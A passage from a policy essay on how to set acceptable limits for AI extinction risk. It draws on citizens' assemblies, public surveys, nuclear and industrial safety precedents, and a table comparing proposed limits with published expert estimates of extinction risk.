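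Cremer and Kemp want deliberative assemblies to examine policies on existential risk, and a wider group of ordinary citizens to approve them. They think this would act as a fail-safe, because people are unlikely to accept a policy that might kill them for the sake of a distant utopia. As evidence of public caution, they cite citizens' assemblies on climate change that recommended sweeping measures, and complaints that the public is too wary of nuclear power and genetically modified crops.

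The nuclear example partly counts against them. The NRC's advisers estimated in 1980 that pollution from a coal plant killed 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity. They proposed capping a reactor's expected cancer deaths at 10 for the same output. A public that rejected such a reactor and burned coal instead would have felt safer, but more people would have died. Caution about AI could similarly lead to more deaths if it delayed medical advances, so an assembly would also need to hear about the risks of waiting.

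### What the surveys measure

To help set a limit, a survey would have to ask how large a chance of catastrophe people would accept, and in return for what. Two surveys from 2026 asked other questions.

The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters between 29 May and 3 June. Of these voters, 27% thought human extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. One in four thought extinction was possible but did not rank AI among their top issues.

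Those voters may not accept the risk, since some may expect extinction only in the distant future or think that no politician can prevent it. The figures also imply that only about 2% of voters both thought extinction likely and put AI in their top two, so most of the people who ranked AI highly must have been worried about something else, perhaps their jobs. The Argument's staff think opinion is still forming and could change quickly in a crisis, so a regulator that relied on this poll might soon have to revise its limit.

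*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of people before and after a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similar rose from 50% to 70%.

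The median exaggerates the change, because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved from one range to the next. The average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of participants did not change their answers. The participants had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and they had to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. In 2023, AI researchers gave a median of 5% when they answered a similar question without that assumption.

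The survey is more useful as evidence about deliberation. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the arguments before, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. Most members of a citizens' assembly on AI would be more like the first group than the experts, so the choice of speakers could strongly affect the outcome. An assembly that met for several weekends and heard from opposing experts would probably depend less on any one speaker.

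### Very small chances and the wording of questions

Some experts told British regulators in the 1980s that people couldn't grasp risk estimates and shouldn't have to discuss them. The Health and Safety Executive disagreed and tried to make the numbers easier to picture. It compared a one in a million chance to picking one particular grain from a pound of sugar, which contains about a million grains.

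That comparison works less well for the limits people have proposed for AI. A one in a billion chance is one grain in about half a ton of sugar. Tonn's limit of 10^-20 is one grain in roughly 250 years of the world's sugar production. These chances differ by a factor of a hundred billion, yet few people could say why they would accept one and refuse the other.

Comparisons with familiar dangers have a different problem. HSE put the yearly chance of death by lightning at 1 in 10 million, and said people ignore it partly because lightning usually kills only one person at a time. An assembly that used lightning as a guide to extinction risk would overlook the biggest difference between the two, which is that extinction would kill everyone.

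The wording of the question also matters. Suppose an AI system carries a 1 in 1,000 yearly risk of extinction. An organiser could accurately describe this as:

- a 99.9% chance that humanity survives the year
- 8 million expected deaths a year
- about a 1 in 13 chance of extinction within an 80-year lifetime.

People might well accept the risk under the first description and reject it under the third. Poll results already depend heavily on the question. In 2023, 70% of American voters agreed that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority, but in 2026 only 6% put AI in their top two issues. Deliberation gives people time to see all the descriptions, but the experiments on punishment suggest that it may change their judgments without making them more consistent. A group's judgments can also be inconsistent even when each member's judgments are consistent.

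A regulator could test for these problems by running several assemblies independently. If their limits fell within a factor of ten of each other, the regulator would have some reason to trust them. If the limits differed by a factor of a million, the right to decide might still justify adopting one of them, but nobody could claim that deliberation had found the correct limit.

Another solution is to have citizens choose a principle and experts turn it into a numerical limit. The NRC did something similar when it used the figure of 0.1% to quantify its goal of "no significant additional risk". Many people could endorse that goal, but 1% and 0.01% are also plausible readings of it. Public approval of the principle would therefore leave experts to choose among limits that differ by as much as a factor of a hundred.

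### Who runs the deliberation

A company that wants a loose limit could influence an assembly by supplying the experts or helping to write the question. AI developers know more about their models than anyone else does, so an assembly would depend on them for much of its evidence. Choosing members by lot would stop companies from picking friendly participants, but it would not remove this dependence.

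The NRC's numbers were stricter than the industry's. The Atomic Industrial Forum had suggested limiting a neighbour's risk to 1 in 100,000 a year, about four times looser than the NRC's two goals combined. It also wanted companies to spend only a tenth of what the NRC proposed for avoiding a given dose of radiation. The NRC later dropped its spending rule from the policy, which suited the industry. But industry pressure may not have been the main reason, because the expert advisers had also warned against relying too much on cost-benefit analysis.

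An assembly that heard only from existential risk researchers might be as one-sided as one that heard only from developers. Cremer and Kemp point out that wealthy donors fund much of the research on existential risk, and that the researchers are not representative of humanity. In the nuclear case, British law partly protected licensing from industry influence. Industry helped nominate members of the commission above HSE, but the commission could not tell HSE how to decide a particular licence.

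### People without a vote

Americans make up about 4% of the world's population. If the United States held a perfectly fair vote to set a limit on the risk of extinction from AI, the other 96% would bear the same risk without any say. That vote can't be enough for someone who thinks people have a right to decide on the risks they bear.

Nuclear power raised a smaller version of this problem. The Health and Safety Executive acknowledged that an accident at some French reactors could affect southern England, but it left those reactors out of its calculations. It described the risk as one that "exists and is accepted", although British voters had no say in French energy policy.

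Cremer and Kemp suggest assemblies of global citizens. These would be fairer, but somebody would still have to decide how to combine the votes. If every country had a veto, the most cautious one would set the limit. If a majority of the world's people decided, the limit might be looser than rich countries want, because poorer people have more to gain from economic growth. Governments would also have to agree beforehand to obey the result, and a government that expected to lose the vote would have little reason to do so.

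Nobody can consult future people. Wales has a commissioner who speaks for future generations, and an assembly on AI risk could give some of its members the same job. Those members would first have to decide what future people would want. Kent thinks they should object to any risk that future people will never exist, while Finneron-Burns thinks people who never exist have no complaint. The members would also have to weigh the benefits that AI might bring to everyone born later.

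A country could instead protect future people by restricting what present voters may decide. The British nuclear principle of giving later generations at least equal protection works this way, and applying it doesn't require guessing how future people would vote. But its authority can't come only from the present majority, because its purpose is to limit what that majority can do.

Extinction also differs from most things people vote on because it is irreversible. The losing side in an election usually accepts the result partly because it can try again. The 49% who lost the vote in the depot's town can campaign for a stricter limit next year, and even if the tank burst before then, the survivors could still campaign. If an AI system killed everyone, nobody could vote again. People who think a majority's authority depends on that second chance therefore have a reason to want a stricter limit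 on extinction risk than on other risks, even if most voters would accept a looser one.

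## Where the positions part, and the evidence on each point

The critics of borrowed limits and the people who propose replacements mostly agree on the history. Few would deny, for example, that the NRC never explained why it chose 0.1% rather than 0.2%. They disagree about whether such a history makes a figure worthless, whether any replacement avoids the same problem, whether a limit can work when nobody can measure the risk well, and whether the exact number matters today.

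### What a bad origin does to a figure

A debunking argument challenges a belief by pointing to what caused it. In the usual form, which Guy Kahane set out in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (2011), a person isn't justified in holding a belief if the process that explains why they hold it doesn't track the truth. In *The Evolution of Morality* (2006), Richard Joyce imagines a pill that makes people believe that Napoleon lost at Waterloo. Anyone who discovers that they took the pill should stop relying on the belief until they find other evidence, even though Napoleon did lose.

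A critic of borrowing risk limits from other fields has to show, limit by limit, that the process behind each one ignored the reasons that matter. Tracing a limit to a statute or a lawsuit is not enough, because every limit has some cause, and so does the critic's own sense that a 10% chance of extinction is too high. The critic can easily make this case against the rule that kept an almost riskless dye off the market. It is harder to make against the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's limit for workers, which the agency matched to the death rate in other industries.

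Even limits that nobody can justify individually may be informative together. In the earlier example, ten regulators each miss the right limit by a random factor of up to ten. The average of their limits on a logarithmic scale will typically be within a factor of about 1.5 of the right one. If the same lobby has made all ten limits 100 times looser, the average will be about 100 times too loose, and adding more regulators won't correct that error.

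A 2022 forecasting tournament with 169 subject experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) showed both effects. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions now have answers. The median forecast was much more accurate than the typical individual's, because individual errors partly cancelled out. But nearly everyone underestimated AI, and taking the median could not correct that shared error. On four tests of AI ability, the experts had given the actual results an average probability of about 25%, and the superforecasters about 10%.

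Limits on individual risk may not be independent enough to average, because a limit copied from another regulator adds no new evidence. Koessler and colleagues found that many regulators use the same figure of 1 in 1 million a year, and that most seem to have reviewed and copied limits from elsewhere.

Limits on accidents that kill 1,000 people vary much more. One British authority accepts a 1 in 1 million yearly chance of such an accident in the transport of dangerous substances, while a Swiss office treats even 1 in 1 billion as unacceptable for fixed installations and tunnels. Someone who thinks such differences are random could still infer an upper limit, since both authorities refuse 1 in 10,000. But both had in mind accidents that leave the rest of society intact. Both limits may therefore be too loose for a global catastrophe, and averaging them wouldn't show by how much.

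A shared bias does less damage if its direction is known. For instance, if lobbying only loosened limits, every existing limit would be an upper bound on the right one. But the dye rule seems to be too strict.

Historians could find out which regulators copied which. Statisticians could test whether limits are stricter where people neither consent to a risk nor benefit from it. If so, that would show that the limits reflect something relevant. A shared bias would be much harder to detect. The forecasters learned about theirs when AI systems exceeded their predictions, but no event can show that 1 in 1 million was the wrong amount of risk to accept.

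### Inputs the replacements share

The proposed replacements were supposed to avoid these problems, but several rely on the same disputed inputs.

| Method | Value of a life | Discounting | Who counts | Separate ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-benefit calculation | Needed | Matters most if waiting is an option | Matters most if waiting is an option | Needed only by people who won't trade lives for gains |
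| Duties to future generations | Not needed | Usually none | Decisive | The result is a ceiling |
| Fixed ceiling | Not needed | Not needed | Affects how strict the ceiling should be | The result is a ceiling |
| Strictest existing standard | Not needed | Not needed | Needed to scale the limit to more deaths | The result is a ceiling |
| Reasonable practicability | Needed | Needed if future people count | Decisive | Needed for large risks that are expensive to reduce |
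| Public deliberation | Left to participants | Left to participants | Needed to decide who takes part | Left to participants |

The dispute over the value of a life matters less than the dispute over whether to count future people. Doubling the value of a life roughly halves the break-even risk in Jones's formula. Counting future people makes Kent's limit ten million times stricter, and counting all future people instead of the British population multiplies the spending that ALARP can require by more than 100,000. Switching methods does not avoid the dispute over future people, because it comes up in almost every row.

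The methods would still disagree even if everyone agreed on the inputs. If only people alive today count, Kent's method gives a limit on extinction risk of about 10^-15 a year, and Jones's formula, with a risk aversion of 2 and a safe system five years away, gives a one-off limit of 1.2%. The limits differ mainly because Jones counts the benefits of AI, while Kent's calculation leaves them out.

Koessler and colleagues suggest a partial reconciliation. Guidance often says that benefits can't justify a risk above the unacceptable level. Koessler and colleagues think this applies when someone uses a limit, and that whoever sets the limit should always consider benefits. A regulator could therefore weigh the benefits once, write down a limit, and refuse to reopen it each time a developer promised a cure for a disease. That might satisfy people who want limits because they distrust developers'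 promises, but not those who think no benefit could ever justify the risk.

Regulators who weigh benefits may still borrow from other industries. Koessler and colleagues describe how maritime regulators applied aviation's ratio of benefit to expected deaths to shipping, using company revenue as the measure of benefit. For AI, this would probably produce too strict a limit, because a developer's revenue leaves out much of the value of a scientific discovery that everyone can use.

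### Limits on risks that nobody can measure well

A numerical limit stops a company from loosening its standard when a launch is near. According to Koessler and colleagues, it also lets the company compare risks from cyberattacks and biological weapons in the same units, makes the company more likely to act on its risk estimates, and leaves it free to find better safeguards.

Opponents of a limit still object mainly that the risk estimates are unreliable. A limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. A company could make this harder to do by splitting the path to a biological attack into steps, such as acquiring a pathogen and releasing it, and giving each step to a different assessor.

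Splitting the estimate into steps creates new problems, though. If an attack has five steps and each has a 10% chance of success, the whole attack has a 1 in 100,000 chance. If the estimate for each step is too low by a factor of two, the result is too low by a factor of 32. Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that the steps are independent, but an attacker skilled enough to acquire a pathogen is more likely to manage the next step too. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) complain in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that work on quantifying AI risk tends to overlook such dependencies.

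Touzet and colleagues want developers to map each path from a hazard to a harm and attach estimates to it, using a model's score on a capability test as one input. They found that all five fields they examined, including nuclear power, finance and submarine operations, combine probabilities with firm guarantees against certain unacceptable events. AI developers can't yet offer strong guarantees because they train their models instead of designing them part by part. In one arrangement Touzet and colleagues propose, regulators would compare developers' results with a tolerance that policymakers had chosen beforehand. Better modelling would therefore improve the estimate but would not supply the limit.

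Risk estimates are further along for cyberattacks than for loss of control. Ziosi and colleagues describe a method that estimates how much AI changes each step of an attack compared with a world without AI, and researchers have applied it to nine models of cyber risk. Cyberattacks are common, so researchers can use data from real attacks to correct those models. Nobody has comparable data on loss of control, and a precise figure for it could make the risk seem better understood than it is.

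Koessler and colleagues conclude that risk limits should inform decisions without determining them. A company that exceeded its limit might have to run further tests, or notify its board or a regulator, who could have the power to veto the release. This approach is sensible while risk estimates are poor. But a company could also keep a capability threshold that breached the limit if the capability was very beneficial, or if it had good reason to distrust the estimate. That restores some of the discretion a limit was meant to remove, so the veto would work better if a regulator held it rather than the company's own board.

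A safety margin would also help. If an estimate could be 100 times too low, a company with a limit of 1 in 10,000 should go ahead only when its estimate is below 1 in 1 million. The EU's Code of Practice requires a margin, but Ziosi and colleagues found that developers often leave it out.

In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their beliefs about long-term risks, so regulators cannot simply trust whoever forecasts smaller events best. A better test would be to compare independent assessments of the same AI system, as with independent citizens' assemblies, and allow a margin for modest differences. The assessors might still share a bias.

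### Limits and estimates on one scale

An unreliable estimate can still settle a decision if every plausible value falls on the same side of the limit. So whether the choice of limit matters at present depends on how far published estimates are from the candidate limits.

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, as putting the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has said 10% to 20%. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers that Kestin and Soares used for comparison, the median estimate for extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power was 5%, and the mean was 16.2%. Researchers are therefore badly split, and many give estimates much higher than the median. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*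 (2025) cites a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task.

Participants in the 2022 tournament gave lower figures. The median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, according to Hadshar, who summarised the AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, has put the risk below 0.01%.

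These estimates cover different periods, so the table converts every estimate and limit to the chance of extinction over ten years. It counts one-off gambles in full, multiplies yearly limits by ten, and spreads longer-term estimates evenly over their periods. Where no period was stated, it uses a century. An estimate exceeds every limit below it.

| Chance over ten years | Limit | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
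| 97% | Bostrom, superintelligence now or never | |
| 13% | Jones, AI now or never, risk aversion of 2 | |
| Over 10% | | Hubinger |
| 2% | Aaronson | |
| 1.2% | Jones, with a safe system five years away | |
| 0.5% | | AI researchers in 2023 (median) |
| 0.4% | | Tournament experts |
| 0.1% | HSE's upper limit for one member of the public | |
| 0.05% | | Tournament superforecasters |
| 1 in 10,000 | The 2026 proposal, with 100 new systems | |
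| Below 1 in 100,000 | | LeCun |
| 1 in 160,000 | ALARP, for a system worth £1 trillion | |
| 3 in 1 million | Compton | |
| 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million | Russell | |
| 10^-14 | Kent, counting people alive now | |
| 10^-19 | Tonn | |
| 10^-21 | Kent, counting future people | |

For someone who accepts Hubinger's estimate of a 10% risk, the choice between the limits hardly matters, because only the comparisons by Bostrom and Jones between going ahead now and never going ahead could permit a risk that high. Anyone who accepts the estimate and still wants to go ahead therefore has to argue mainly about whether waiting would help.

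Hubinger's estimate concerns future systems. Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* reports that he considers the risk from existing models "low", so a limit that applied only to each new release might not stop anything today, even if his estimate for the decade is right. A regulator who wanted to act on his estimate would need to limit the total risk or the development of more dangerous systems.

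The superforecasters' 0.05% is within Aaronson's limit but far above Compton's and Russell's. The even spread also obscures when they expected the danger, since they put the chance of extinction by 2030 at only 1 in 1 million, which is within Compton's limit. The experts put it at 0.02%, well above that limit.

Those forecasts date from October 2022, and the superforecasters gave only a 2.3% chance to the gold-medal performance that AI achieved at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. If they underestimated AI's abilities, they may have underestimated its dangers too. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts in May and June 2026 how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity by 2030. The median answer was 0.08% if AI progressed slowly and 1% if it progressed rapidly, to the point of matching the best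 people at mental and physical tasks. Evidence about the pace of progress could therefore change the estimate by a factor of more than ten.

These figures don't belong in the table because they are for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, not for extinction. The same caution applies to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which reports that experts thought 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. Its definition of catastrophe included $100 billion in damage or the collapse of privacy. Even a cautious regulator might accept a higher risk of those than of extinction.

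LeCun's estimate could satisfy even some of the strict limits. He has also called extinction from AI less likely than extinction from an asteroid. On Kent's asteroid figures, a risk that low would meet at least the looser end of Russell's range, but it would far exceed Kent's own limits.

Other sceptics give no number. The mathematician Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, accepts that AI can solve problems that defeated generations of mathematicians, but denies that this makes runaway self-improvement likely. AI systems already improve parts of their own machinery under human direction. Klainerman compares this to biologists making many of a cell's components without being able to assemble them into a living cell.

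Klainerman's argument is a reason to lower an estimate of the risk, but it would have to be extremely strong to bring the estimate below the strict limits. Suppose someone thinks there is no risk if Klainerman is right and a 10% risk if he is wrong. They would have to be more than 99.997% sure that he is right to meet Compton's limit. His argument also does little to rule out an AI-assisted epidemic, since a model wouldn't have to improve itself to help someone make a pathogen.

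### Agreement without a shared reason

In a 1995 article, Sunstein described "incompletely theorized agreements", in which people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. Some people want to protect endangered species for the species' own sake and others for the medicines they might yield, but both groups can support the same law.

Häggström, Russell, Kent and Jones could all support a ban on a dangerous AI system without agreeing on how much future people count or whether benefits can justify a risk of extinction. Suppose a regulator is convinced that a system has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and that five years of work would make it safe. Häggström would reject the system because nobody asked the people at risk, Russell because society requires nuclear reactors to be far safer, and Kent because of the expected deaths. Jones's formula gives the same answer because the expected loss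 from waiting is smaller than the expected loss from deploying the system now.

But this agreement depends on the estimate of the risk. LeCun might accept all these reasons and still oppose the ban, because he thinks the risk is tiny. Evidence about the risk could change his mind, but further argument about the right limit probably couldn't.

The agreement could also break down if safety work succeeded only partly. If the developer cut the risk to 0.5% and further work would not lower it, Aaronson's limit and Jones's formula would allow the release, but the risk would still be about 50,000 times higher than Russell's loosest limit. The developer would reasonably want to know beforehand how much safer the system had to be, and the ban's supporters would give different answers.
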